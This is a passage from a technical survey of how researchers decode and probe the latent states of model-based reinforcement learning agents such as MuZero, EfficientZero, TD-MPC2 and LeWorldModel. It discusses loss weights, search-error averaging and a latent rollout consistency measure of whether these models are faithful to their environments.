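Answering the question that EfficientZero's images leave open requires a new decoder, fitted to unrolled states $z^k$ and the observations $o_{t+k}$ that actually followed. Researchers could freeze the agent trained without the consistency loss and fit a separate decoder for each number of imagined steps $k$.

If the new decoder fails as well, the future may simply have been unpredictable. A third decoder can test for this. It receives the encoded state $h(o_t)$ and the list of actions, and it predicts $o_{t+k}$ directly, without using the agent's dynamics network. Since the agent computes $z^k$ from exactly these inputs,

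$$I(z^k;\,o_{t+k})\ \le\ I\big(h(o_t),a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+k};\,o_{t+k}\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The unrolled state can never contain more about the future frame than the third decoder's inputs do.

| New decoder on unrolled states | Decoder given encoded state and actions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The dynamics network kept the information but stored it differently |
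| Fails | Succeeds | The dynamics network lost the information or made it very hard to read |
| Fails | Fails | The encoded state and the actions were not enough to predict the frame |

The test also needs to detect when a decoder redraws the current frame instead of the future one. EfficientZero's dynamics network adds its input to its output, so traces of the current frame could easily survive in the unrolled states. Consecutive Atari frames look so similar that redrawing the current one could give a low error. Measuring the error only on objects that have moved would reveal this.

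Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, came close to such a test with another model, LeWorldModel. They fitted a decoder only to the model's encoded states, to output physical variables such as positions and angles instead of pixels. They then measured the decoder's error on the encoding of the next observation and subtracted it from the error on the model's prediction of that encoding. A perfect prediction would make the difference zero, even if the decoder was bad.

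In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the model's predictions accounted for only 0.3% of the total error. Nearly all the error was already present when the decoder used the encoding of the real frame, so the total error barely measured prediction quality.

Cheung and He also measured the distance between predicted and encoded states, to check that the decoder was not simply failing on unfamiliar predicted states. Across 15 checkpoints of the model on PushT, this distance had a correlation of 0.85 with the extra decoding error, but on single transitions the two were almost unrelated.

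This check works reasonably well for LeWorldModel, which is trained to make its predictions match its encodings, but it would not work for plain MuZero. In the ball example, $(0,x)$ and $(0,0)$ are both far from $(x,0)$, so a large distance could mean either that $x$ moved to the other coordinate or that it was lost. For MuZero, only a decoder fitted to the unrolled states can distinguish the two cases.

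Decoding error again did not reliably predict planning success. One extra epoch of training on PushT cut the decoded prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more epochs cut the error by another 11%, but success stayed about the same.

### Few studies since 2021

Few researchers have since fitted decoders or probes to a MuZero agent without letting them affect its training. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) decoded observations from both board games and Atari, but trained the decoder together with the agent. Popovici's reconstructions also came from a jointly trained decoder. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) examined MuZero's model by measuring how well it evaluates unfamiliar policies, without decoding its states.

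*UniZero* reports that a reconstruction loss barely changed its agent's performance in Pong and in a memory task, and suggests that the latent states mainly encode task-relevant information. A decoder fitted to the frozen agent could show whether they do, which the scores alone can't.

The method is now common, but mostly in work on other kinds of model, such as *LeWorldModel* and *H-JEPA*. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* fits linear probes to two models, including the Atari world model IRIS, and recovers object positions and scores from both. When it shifts the internal states along the probe directions, the models' predictions change accordingly. None of the three MuZero studies from 2021 included such a test.

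## Board positions and game screens from a MuZero trained with its decoder

The frozen-agent studies of 2021 covered control tasks and video games but no board games, where MuZero's model works best. Guei and colleagues trained a decoder together with the agent on two board games, 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board), and three video games, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder recovered board positions almost perfectly and game screens less well, and its images became worse the further the dynamics network predicted beyond the last real observation.

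The decoder's loss also shaped the latent states, so the images are better evidence of how this model behaves during a search than of what a MuZero trained without a decoder would have stored.

### Five agents and their decoders

Guei and colleagues added two weighted terms to MuZero's own loss:

$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d\sum_{k=0}^{5}\ell^{d}\big(o_{t+k},D(z^k)\big)+\lambda_c\sum_{k=1}^{5}\ell^{c}\big(h(o_{t+k}),z^k\big)$$

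The $\lambda_d$ term trains the decoder $D$, the encoder and the dynamics network to make each observation recoverable, both from the encoded state ($k=0$) and from unrolled states up to five steps ahead. The $\lambda_c$ term is a consistency loss like the one Ye and colleagues used in EfficientZero. For the board games, the researchers set $\lambda_d = 1$ and $\lambda_c = 0$. Atari screens are visually more complex, so for those games they raised $\lambda_d$ to 25 and $\lambda_c$ to 1.

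In Go, the decoder returns 18 planes of 9 × 9 points. Sixteen mark each player's stones over the last eight turns, and two show whose turn it is. In Gomoku, it returns only the current stones and the player to move. The Atari agents receive eight frames with their actions, but the decoder returns only the latest frame. A ball's direction of motion therefore affects the reconstruction loss only through the later frames, which the decoder must recover from unrolled states.

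To check whether the decoder harmed play, Guei and colleagues trained a second agent for each game with $\lambda_d=0$. The board-game scores are Elo ratings from 200 games, with the rating of the agent that has no decoder fixed at 1,000. The Atari scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Images from encoded states | Images from unrolled states |
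|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Accurate stones | Blurry by 20 steps |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Mostly accurate, some false, blurry stones | Blurry by 20 steps |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Ball missing | Paddle and bricks can blur |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 | Moving objects unclear | Pac-Man and ghosts can blur |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball blurry | Ball and score can blur |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder did not significantly affect play. The comparison is rough, because it uses one agent per setting. The Go agent with a decoder led by 89 Elo points, which means winning about 62% of the games, but this gain may be chance. When the researchers trained Go agents with eight combinations of the two weights, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 without any trend. In Atari, the agents without a decoder kept the consistency loss, so neither agent in those comparisons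 is a plain MuZero.

### What the images contained

The Breakout images are the clearest case of a decoder missing information that the latent state must have carried in some form. They omit the ball even when the decoder works from the encoding of the current screen. Yet the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without information about where the ball was going. The decoder probably left out the ball because it covers so few pixels, a problem that the worst-pixel term in Anand and colleagues' loss addresses.

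The images were worse for positions from the start of training, when the agent still played badly. Guei and colleagues gave these positions to the fully trained agent, and the decoder drew blurry stones on empty points and left out bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball. These errors suggest that the encoder, the decoder or both relied partly on which arrangements are common in skilled play. If both had handled each point of the board separately, a senseless arrangement of stones would have been as easy to recover as a sensible one.

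Boards decoded from unrolled states were accurate for a few steps but blurry by 20 steps, four times the range used in training. In Atari, mistakes appeared sooner, especially in small moving objects. The Atari images were still much clearer than those from EfficientZero, and Guei and colleagues suggest this may be because they gave the decoder a higher weight. But Ye and colleagues fitted their decoder to a frozen agent, so reconstruction had no weight in EfficientZero's training.

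In a longer test, the model received only the first observation of a game and then every action the players took. Guei and colleagues compared the decoded observations with the real ones using principal component analysis. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded game followed the real one to the end, apart from several mistakes. In the Atari games, the decoded observations diverged from the real ones after long unrolling, but stayed close when the model had received a real observation five steps earlier.

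Guei and colleagues attribute the gap between board games and Atari mainly to visual complexity, but the actions may also explain it. A Gomoku position is the set of moves played so far, and the dynamics network receives each move as input, so it can recover the board by remembering the moves and alternating the colours. In Go, it also has to work out captures. In Ms. Pac-Man, the joystick actions don't determine where the ghosts go, so the network has to predict their movements. Accurate boards after a long unroll therefore demonstrate good memory and, in Go, some knowledge of the rules, but they are not comparable with predicting a video game.

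The errors in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man stopped growing after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues suggest that the model may keep its errors from growing indefinitely. But the errors could also have leveled off because the predictions were already about as wrong as they could get. If the decoded image has turned into an average screen, its expected squared error equals the variance of the real screens, and further unrolling can't make it much worse.

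### A decoded search tree

Nodes below the root of MuZero's search tree can represent positions that break the rules. Guei and colleagues decoded a small Gomoku search tree that contains some of these nodes, and placed each decoded board next to a diagram of the moves that led to it.

Guei and colleagues discuss ten nodes. Five follow the rules, and their decoded boards are accurate. At another, a player has put a stone on an occupied point, and the other four continue a game that Black has already won. The decoded boards for these last five nodes are blurry, which Guei and colleagues interpret as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with such states.

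Training uses recorded games, which contain no illegal moves, so neither the dynamics network nor the decoder has been trained on a stone played on an occupied point. Either network could cause the blur. But the decoder produces clear images of legal positions in the same tree, so the blur does at least indicate that the states after illegal moves are unusual.

Positions beyond the end of the game are common in some searches. They make up more of the tree when the game is within about five moves of its end and when the search runs more simulations, for example 1,600 per move. Near the end of the game, the search has fewer legal continuations to explore, and nothing stops it from exploring illegal ones.

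One of the decoded nodes shows why this does little harm. The search continues after Black has won, and White then also completes five in a row. The predicted value still favours Black, and it is even higher at three later nodes than at a legal position earlier in the tree.

To find out how long such values stay accurate, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model from the first position of each of 500 games to 100 steps past the last position. They compared the predicted values with each game's actual result. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

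Training may explain part of this. In the original MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues treated the end of a game as a state that repeats forever with the same value, which trains the networks to keep predicting the result. If the Gomoku agent was trained the same way, its training included positions up to five steps past the end.

The test also suggests that the latent state retains the game's result for longer than it retains a clear picture of the board. Gomoku games usually last 30 to 40 moves, so the model had unrolled at least that many steps when it predicted the winner, whereas the decoded boards were blurry after 20. The node with two completed rows also supports this. When both players have five in a row, the board doesn't show who got there first, and the Gomoku agent's observations contain no earlier positions. If the value depends on who won first, the unrolled state must hold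 information that no single observation of that board would contain. Value equivalence would lead one to expect this, since the winner determines the value and the exact stones no longer matter.

### Why search tolerates inaccurate states

According to Guei and colleagues, MuZero plays well because its tree search scores a move by averaging over many nodes, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

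They measured this along real games. Starting from $o_t$, let $\hat v^{\,n}$ be the value that the agent predicts after $n$ imagined steps, and let $v_n$ be the value that it predicts from the encoding of the real observation at that moment. The average error over $N$ steps is

$$\Delta_N=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\hat v^{\,n}-v_n\right).$$

The values of $N$ were 1, 15 and 30. In the board games, these are the average depths of search trees with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations.

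In Go, averaging reduced the error considerably. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2, and averaging over 30 steps gave almost the same result as averaging over 15 because most games end before a 30-step average is complete. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference because the values were consistently too high or consistently too low, so the errors did not cancel out.

The theoretical argument starts from the classical result that tree search finds the best action if it runs long enough. Suppose action $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and each simulation returns this value plus an error. The average after many simulations is $\mu_i+\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the average error. If $\Delta_i$ shrinks to zero for every action, the classical result still holds. Based on their measurements, Guei and colleagues assume that individual errors tend to grow with depth and that the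 average error tends to shrink as the search adds more values.

The Pong result contradicts the second assumption. There is also a general reason to doubt it, which is that errors along one branch are unlikely to be independent. The dynamics network computes each unrolled state from the one before, so a misplaced stone at step 3 is probably still misplaced at step 4. If each error has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

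$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

With $\sigma=0.2$ and 15 independent errors, this is 0.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.15, and no amount of search could reduce it below 0.14.

The measurements also come from lines that the players actually followed. A search spends most of its time on actions that look good, including bad actions whose values the model overestimates. The average error at the nodes it visits could therefore be biased upwards even if the errors on real games average to zero. The test also leaves out illegal positions and positions past the end of the game.

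However, the condition is stricter than necessary in one respect, because the search only has to rank the actions correctly. Errors that are equal for all actions don't change the ranking. Suppose two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5. If the model overestimates both by 0.2, the search still picks the better one, but if it overestimates only the second by 0.2, the search picks the wrong one. This could be why the consistent errors in Pong are harmless.

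Another experiment varied the number of simulations per move. The agents had trained with only 16 simulations in board games and 18 in Atari. The Go and Gomoku agents became stronger with more simulations. The Pong agent stayed the same, but it was already close to the maximum score of 21, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its model. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suspect that accumulated value errors harmed the search.

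An earlier experiment supports this suspicion for Ms. Pac-Man. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave trained MuZero agents larger search budgets, first with their learned model and then with the real game simulator. With the simulator, more search almost always raised scores in Ms. Pac-Man (rank correlation 0.97). With the learned model, the correlation was −0.23, not significantly different from zero. The search could evidently benefit from a larger budget if the model was accurate enough.

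Hamrick and colleagues' results also suggest a simpler reason why poor unrolled states need not ruin play. They trained agents with search, then had them act from the policy network alone, so that the agents used only encoded states during play. On a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and the full agent 100, these agents scored 92.5 in Ms. Pac-Man but only 55.5 in 9 × 9 Go. Bad unrolled states can therefore be nearly harmless during play in Ms. Pac-Man, because the agent hardly needs them. The agent needs them much more in Go, so more of the explanation there is left to averaging.

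### Equal play with different latent states

Since the decoder barely changed how well the agents played, it's tempting to conclude that it barely changed their latent states and that a plain MuZero stores the same boards and screens. This doesn't follow. Take a plain agent with encoder $h$, dynamics network $g$ and prediction network $f$, and attach a copy of the observation to its latent state:

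$$h'(o)=(h(o),\,o),\qquad g'\big((z,e),a\big)=\big(g(z,a),\,q(e,a)\big),\qquad f'(z,e)=f(z)$$

Here $e$ is the attached part and $q$ is any network that predicts the next observation. The prediction network does not use $e$, and $e$ never affects $z$, so the new agent builds the same search trees as the old one and makes the same moves. A decoder can recover the whole screen from the new agent's latent state by copying $e$, while the old agent's latent state may be missing much of the screen.

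A MuZero trained with its decoder could store the score display in Breakout even if a plain agent doesn't. The points already on the display don't affect how many more the agent can earn, so a plain agent gains little by storing the digits, but a reconstruction loss penalizes leaving them out.

The experiments with different loss weights are consistent with this. In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong at decoder weights of 1 and 15 and much better at 25 and 35. The consistency loss also made them markedly clearer. The scores did not follow the same trend, and the best of the eight Breakout agents, with 384 points, had a decoder weight of only 1. In Go, all the weights gave clear boards. Stones were misplaced only at weights below 1, in a *ko*, a position where the players could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it.

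The Breakout result has another possible explanation, because the weight also changes how fast the decoder itself learns. Guei and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, in which a basic step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the decoder's weights $\phi$ and the agent's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\phi=-\eta\,\lambda_d\nabla_\phi L_d,\qquad \Delta\theta=-\eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_c\nabla_\theta L_c+\lambda_d\nabla_\theta L_d\right),$$

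where $L_d$ and $L_c$ are the reconstruction and consistency losses. With the same gradients and no clipping, raising $\lambda_d$ from 1 to 25 makes the decoder's steps 25 times larger. The poor images at low weights could therefore come from a decoder that had not finished learning, even if the latent states contained the whole screen.

One could separate the two explanations by training an agent with $\lambda_d=0$, freezing it, and then fitting a decoder to it until the error stops falling. Guei and colleagues have released their five agents with decoders, but freezing those would not separate the explanations, because their encoders have already learned from the reconstruction loss.

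Hamrick and colleagues found direct signs that such a loss changes the model. They added it to MuZero in three simulated control tasks and two games with pixel observations, Minipacman and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but did not test it in Go. Final performance was "relatively unchanged", a result that Guei and colleagues cite in support of their own. But performance began to rise sooner in every task except one, and Hamrick and colleagues report that the model became more accurate.

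The largest effect was in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a double pendulum and is rewarded only rarely. One variant of MuZero used search to compute its training targets but never to choose its actions. This variant learned nothing in Acrobot without the reconstruction loss but earned rewards with it. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the plain model had been "impoverished" in a way that let errors build up. This weakness did not show in the full agent, which solved the task with or without the reconstruction loss.

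*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* suggests that learning a policy may require a richer latent state than planning does. The Acrobot result would also fit this suggestion, since that variant acted from its policy alone, but one task is not enough to test it.

### Reconstruction losses in smaller experiments

The effect on play isn't always small. In short Atari experiments, Popovici compared the consistency and reconstruction losses over ten runs per setting in Pong and five in the other games. Scholz, Weber and colleagues tested the same two kinds of loss in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision* (2021), averaging over 32 runs on CartPole and 25 on LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The table lists mean scores.

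| Task | Study | Plain MuZero | With consistency loss | With reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Popovici | 7.4 | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| Breakout | Popovici | 65.8 | 87.6 | 44.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Popovici | 923 | 649 | 644 |
| CartPole | Scholz and colleagues | 281 | 296 | 376 |
| LunarLander | Scholz and colleagues | −35 | 32 | 43 |

Reconstruction helped in the two control tasks and hurt in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. The size of the observation probably matters. CartPole's observation has four numbers and LunarLander's has eight. Scholz and colleagues used latent states of eight and ten numbers, so an agent could easily store the whole observation. An Atari agent with little data has to learn to reproduce thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant to the score.

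Scores varied widely between runs. Popovici's plain agents scored between −1.9 and 19.4 in Pong, so the small gain from reconstruction there is not evidence that it helps. In Breakout, one plain run reached 135 points while the other four stayed between 35 and 55. This much variation is another reason to be cautious about Guei and colleagues' comparisons of single agents, although their agents trained for longer.

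Popovici also decoded Pong frames one step ahead at different stages of training. The score and the boundary lines appeared first. The paddles and the ball, which matter more for playing, became clearer later and still had visible flaws at the end.

Scholz and colleagues also trained some agents for 5,000 steps on the reconstruction and consistency losses alone, before introducing reward. In LunarLander, these agents then reached an average score of 0 in about half the usual number of steps, so a latent state learned without reward was evidently a good basis for predicting rewards later. In CartPole, the same pretraining led to worse final scores, perhaps because the networks had settled too early on an unsuitable representation. Scholz and colleagues did not measure whether either loss made encoded and unrolled states more alike.

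### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

No published study appears to have fitted a decoder or probe to a frozen MuZero agent that plays a board game. The closest work concerns AlphaZero, which also learns only from game results and its own searches. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) fitted sparse linear probes to every layer of the frozen network, using 100,000 positions from human games for most concepts. The probes predicted chess concepts such as threats, as well as the chess program Stockfish's overall evaluation, for which $R^2$ exceeded 0.75 from the tenth of 20 layers onwards. They often did better on the network's layers than on the raw board, so the network had made the concepts easier to recover linearly. Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to recover from an early layer and much harder to recover from later ones. A probe of MuZero's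 latent state could also miss such concepts, depending on where the encoder ends. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them. These results make it plausible that MuZero's encoded states contain similar concepts, but they are not evidence about its unrolled states, because AlphaZero applies the real rules of chess and receives the true board at every node of its search.

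## Recovering positions and velocities from TD-MPC2

The evidence on MuZero consists largely of decoded images judged by eye, but for TD-MPC2 researchers have measured individual physical variables. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Rodrigo Gonzalez Laiz and Steffen Schneider of Helmholtz Munich fitted probes to frozen agents trained on three simple control tasks. The probes recovered positions accurately and velocities less accurately. TD-MPC2's unrolled states stayed close to its encodings of what actually happened when it observed the physical state directly, but not when it learned from images.

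### The definition of a faithful latent model

The definition applies to deterministic environments. Let $F(s,a)$ be the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, and let $\varphi(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder computes when the environment is in state $s$. A latent model with dynamics network $d$ is faithful if

$$d(\varphi(s),a)=\varphi(F(s,a))\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a,\qquad \varphi(s)\ne\varphi(s')\ \text{ whenever } s\ne s'.$$

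The first condition is dynamics equivariance, which means that predicting the next latent state gives the same result as stepping the environment and encoding its next state. The second is injectivity, meaning no two environment states share a latent state.

The earlier example of a cart with $p_{t+1}=0.9p_t+0.1v_t$ and $v_{t+1}=0.9v_t$ shows what each condition adds. Suppose an encoder outputs $(p+v,\ p-v)$. The rule

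$$(z_1,z_2)\mapsto(0.95z_1-0.05z_2,\ \ 0.05z_1+0.85z_2)$$

reproduces the cart's motion exactly in these coordinates, so the model is faithful although neither number is a position or a velocity. An encoder that outputs only $v$ satisfies equivariance with the rule $z\mapsto0.9z$, but it loses the position. An encoder that outputs only $p$ fails both conditions, because carts with the same position but different velocities share a latent state and then move to different places.

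To measure equivariance, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of an episode, apply the dynamics network $H$ times with the recorded actions, and compare the unrolled state $z^H$ with $u$, the encoding of what the agent really observed at step $H$. For coordinate $j$ of the latent state, with sums over episodes $e$,

$$R_j^2=1-\frac{\sum_e\left(u_{e,j}-z^H_{e,j}\right)^2}{V_j},\qquad V_j=\sum_e\left(u_{e,j}-\bar u_j\right)^2,\qquad \mathrm{LRC}(H)=\frac{\sum_j V_jR_j^2}{\sum_j V_j}.$$

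As with any $R^2$, perfect predictions score 100% and always predicting the average scores 0%. The weights $V_j$ cancel the denominators, so LRC is one minus the total squared error divided by the total variance. The typical error is $\sqrt{0.026}$, or 16%, of the spread of the encodings when LRC is 97.4%, and 84% when LRC is 29.6%.

The weighting gives the most influence to the coordinates that vary most. If the model perfectly predicts a coordinate with a variance of 9 but does no better than the average on another with a variance of 1, LRC is 90%. A high score also doesn't show that the encoder is injective. The encoder that keeps only the cart's velocity would score 100% at every horizon, so the study also uses probes.

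### Agents, tasks and probes

The study compares three families of models with different training objectives. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards, values and a consistency loss. DreamerV3 learns from rewards and reconstructing its observations. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns only to predict its next latent state, with a second loss that keeps the latent states from collapsing to a single point.

Each model learned three tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright by applying torque at the pivot, and the state is the cosine and sine of the pole's angle and its angular velocity. CartPole is the cart-and-pole task described earlier, with a state of five numbers. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must bring its fingertip to a small target, and the state has six numbers. The researchers chose these small systems because a model that can't learn their dynamics is unlikely to learn harder ones.

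For each task, the researchers trained four agents of each family on the physical state and four on images, each with a different random seed. The images were 64 × 64 pixels for TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, and 224 × 224 pixels for LeWM. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 trained for up to a million steps. LeWM's published code has no version for physical states, so the researchers wrote one.

The test episodes came from a random policy whose actions drift smoothly, with occasional bursts of high energy that drive the system to unusual angles and speeds. On these episodes they fitted a nonlinear probe, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, for each variable. They divided its mean absolute error by that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets:

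$$\epsilon=100\times\frac{\text{error of the probe}}{\text{error of the control}}$$

A value of 0% is perfect, and 100% means that the probe did no better than guessing a typical value.

### Accurate positions, fainter velocities

Across the three families, the normalised error for positions and angles was 0–7% in most conditions and was similar whether the model learned from states or images. For velocities, the error was 3–22% and was consistently much lower for models trained on states.

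The study gives exact velocity errors for CartPole. Each table cell gives LRC at ten steps followed by the normalised velocity error, both in percent. In the row for images, TD-MPC2 and LeWM receive three frames at a time, while DreamerV3 receives one but carries a memory from step to step.

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | 95.2 / 2.28 | 97.4 / 1.18 | 100.0 / 0.73 |
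| Images | 63.8 / 9.51 | 29.6 / 11.45 | 96.7 / 10.16 |
| Images and true velocities | 37.9 / 8.06 | 80.8 / 1.90 | 99.6 / 1.29 |
| Single image | – | 27.7 / 130.61 | 79.4 / 130.39 |
| Single image and true velocities | – | 79.5 / 1.81 | 99.3 / 1.28 |

The table suggests that velocity is hard to recover from TD-MPC2's latent states mainly because the agent observes images, rather than because velocity affects the reward only indirectly. The TD-MPC2 agents in the first two rows learned the same task from the same reward, but the velocity error was 1.18% for the agent that observed states and 11.45% for the one that observed images. LeWM, which never receives a reward, shows almost the same increase.

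The images themselves make velocity hard to obtain. Suppose a model locates the cart in each frame with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and estimates velocity from the first and last of three frames that are $\Delta t$ apart. The estimate then has an error of

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{2\,\Delta t}.$$

With $\Delta t=0.02$ seconds and $\sigma=0.5$ cm, this is about 18 cm per second, so a small error in position becomes a large one in velocity. LeWM's velocity error was similar, even though its frames have 3.5 times as many pixels in each direction. If resolution were the limit, the finer images should have reduced the error.

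With a single frame, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than the control. A still image shows no motion, so the probe probably fitted noise in the latent state that did not recur in the test episodes. This confirms that the velocities recovered from three frames came from differences between those frames.

DreamerV3 is the most useful comparison for judging what a decoder contributes, and for velocity in CartPole the decoder made little difference. DreamerV3's reconstruction loss trains it to keep whatever is visible in the image, yet its velocity error was 9.51%, only slightly below TD-MPC2's. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026), a study of interventions on a pendulum, suggests that TD-MPC2's lack of a decoder may explain the weaknesses the study found, but it did not test a model that has one.

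The comparison with LeWM is less direct. *LeWorldModel* describes an encoder that processes one frame at a time, and only the network that predicts the next latent state receives a history. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore gave the probe three consecutive latent states for LeWM's images, but only one for TD-MPC2. This let the probe combine information across frames for LeWM, whereas TD-MPC2's encoder had to combine the three frames itself.

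These figures don't show that training put the velocities into the latent state, because there are no untrained encoders for comparison. In the rows with the physical state or the true velocities, the encoder receives velocity as input, and an encoder with random weights might preserve it just as well.

### Predictions over ten and thirty steps

TD-MPC2 agents that observed the physical state predicted their own encodings well, with an LRC of 97.4% after ten steps and 83.4% after thirty steps (about 0.6 seconds). Agents that observed images had an LRC of only 29.6% after ten steps.

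To find out how much of this drop comes from poor velocity estimates, the researchers trained new agents that received the true velocities along with the images. A small network turned the two velocities into 16 numbers, which the encoder combined with its image features. The agents received the velocities only when they encoded a real observation, so the dynamics network had to predict how the velocities would change after that. LRC at ten steps rose to 80.8%, so imprecise velocities account for much of the drop.

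The benefit did not last, at least for the agents that saw only one frame. With true velocities, their LRC was 79.5% after ten steps but 5.0% after thirty, far below the 83.4% of the agents trained on states. Their velocity error was 1.81%, so they started with nearly everything they needed to predict the motion.

Part of the remaining difficulty may lie in how images encode the state. To test this without images, the researchers applied up to three layers of the invertible scrambling described earlier to CartPole's five state numbers. Their main results are for LeWM, whose objective is closest to the definition of faithfulness. Both LRC and reward fell with more layers, and LeWM solved the task only with the original numbers or one layer. The position error was about 0.5% with one layer and more than 1.5% with two. LeWM received the full state each time, so it must have failed to learn a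 good representation of it.

The table also shows that when the researchers removed two of TD-MPC2's three frames, velocity became undetectable in its latent states, but LRC barely changed, from 29.6% to 27.7%. This is harder to explain, but one reason may be that the prediction target also changed. An encoder that sees a single frame can't record velocity, so the dynamics network no longer has to predict it. Removing frames therefore gives the network less information to predict from but an easier target, and LRC measures only the net effect.

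LRC also predicted reward poorly. Supplying the true velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's LRC at ten steps but had little effect on its reward. LeWM trained on images had an LRC of 96.7% and a reward of 151, while TD-MPC2 with one image and the true velocities reached a reward of 865.

The difference comes largely from how the two models plan. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, about 0.06 seconds, and its value network estimates the return after that, so it can swing up the pole without accurately predicting the next half second. LeWM has no value network, so its planner has to find the swing-up by unrolling the model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's value and policy networks may hold predictive information that makes up for errors in the dynamics network.

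The researchers also applied their probes to unrolled states and plotted the decoded pole angle against the real one. With image input, the two diverged within thirty steps in all three families. Errors in the decoded velocities were largest at high speeds, where the system changes fastest. But as with EfficientZero's images, the unrolled states may still have contained the right angle in a form that these probes could not read. The probes are most likely to fail in this way where LRC is low, because the unrolled states there are far from the encoded ones.

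### The conclusion that no model was faithful

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. LeWM trained on CartPole's physical state is a near-exception in their table, with an LRC of 100.0% at ten steps and 99.9% at thirty, a velocity error of 0.73% and a reward of 757. However, it had the advantages that half of its training episodes came from the same random policy as the test episodes, and that its planner used a network trained on simulator states to decode each predicted latent state before scoring it. The conclusion is safer for models trained on images. The researchers describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model.

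For TD-MPC2, the definition is arguably stricter than the agent needs, because value equivalence does not require injectivity. In Reacher, rotating the arm and the target together around the shoulder changes neither the reward nor the effect of any torque. An agent could give all these rotated scenes the same latent state and still plan perfectly, but it would be unfaithful under the definition.

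The best reply is that TD-MPC2's low scores concern equivariance. An agent that gave the rotated scenes the same encoding could still reach an LRC of 100% by predicting its own next encoding exactly. The bisimulation that TD-MPC2's loss aims for also requires the dynamics network's predictions to match the encoder's output in this way. Dropping injectivity from the definition would therefore not raise the score of 29.6%.

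The random test policy is a more serious problem for the comparison between families. TD-MPC2 learned mostly from its own increasingly skilled behaviour, so its training data may rarely have included a pole spinning fast in a random direction. LeWM trained on 1,000 random episodes and 1,000 from a skilled TD-MPC2 agent. The gap between 29.6% and 96.7% with image input could therefore come from the training data as well as the objective. The two models also differ in architecture, and LeWM's predictor takes three latent states at once.

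Unfamiliar states alone can't easily explain TD-MPC2's low score, though. The agents trained on physical states also learned from their own behaviour, and they reached 97.4% on random episodes. An image encoder may generalise less well to unfamiliar scenes, but that would itself be a failure to represent the environment. TD-MPC2's planner also evaluates many poor action sequences, so the dynamics network has to predict the results of actions that the agent would never choose. The researchers recorded episodes from skilled policies too, but they measured LRC on the random ones, so they didn't test how well the model predicts from the states that the agent normally reaches.

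LRC also compares the model only with its own encoder, not with an outside standard. The researchers showed why this is a problem using a planner that had the exact simulator as its dynamics model. When they added noise to the encoder, LRC fell sharply, although a probe could still decode the state well and the reward could stay high. A low LRC can therefore come from a noisy encoder even if the dynamics are perfect.

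The comparison is fairer for TD-MPC2 than for a plain MuZero agent because the consistency loss trains TD-MPC2's dynamics network to match its encoder. A low LRC therefore means the agent fails at something it was trained to do. However, the training covers only three steps and gives the later ones less weight. Hansen and colleagues designed the agent to predict returns accurately, and argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. Ten steps is also more than three times as far as TD-MPC2 ever unrolls its model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider partly answer this by reporting that predictions can be inaccurate just a few steps ahead. The agents trained on states also stayed consistent at ten steps after the same three-step training. An LRC for TD-MPC2's first three steps, measured along its own behaviour, would be more informative about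 the predictions it actually uses.

### Other probes and decoders

Few other researchers have looked inside TD-MPC agents. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested whether a probe fitted in one place works in another. They trained the original TD-MPC for 100,000 steps in one room of a grid world, with six seeds, and froze it. They then fitted linear probes for the agent's direction and its position within the room, and applied them in other rooms.

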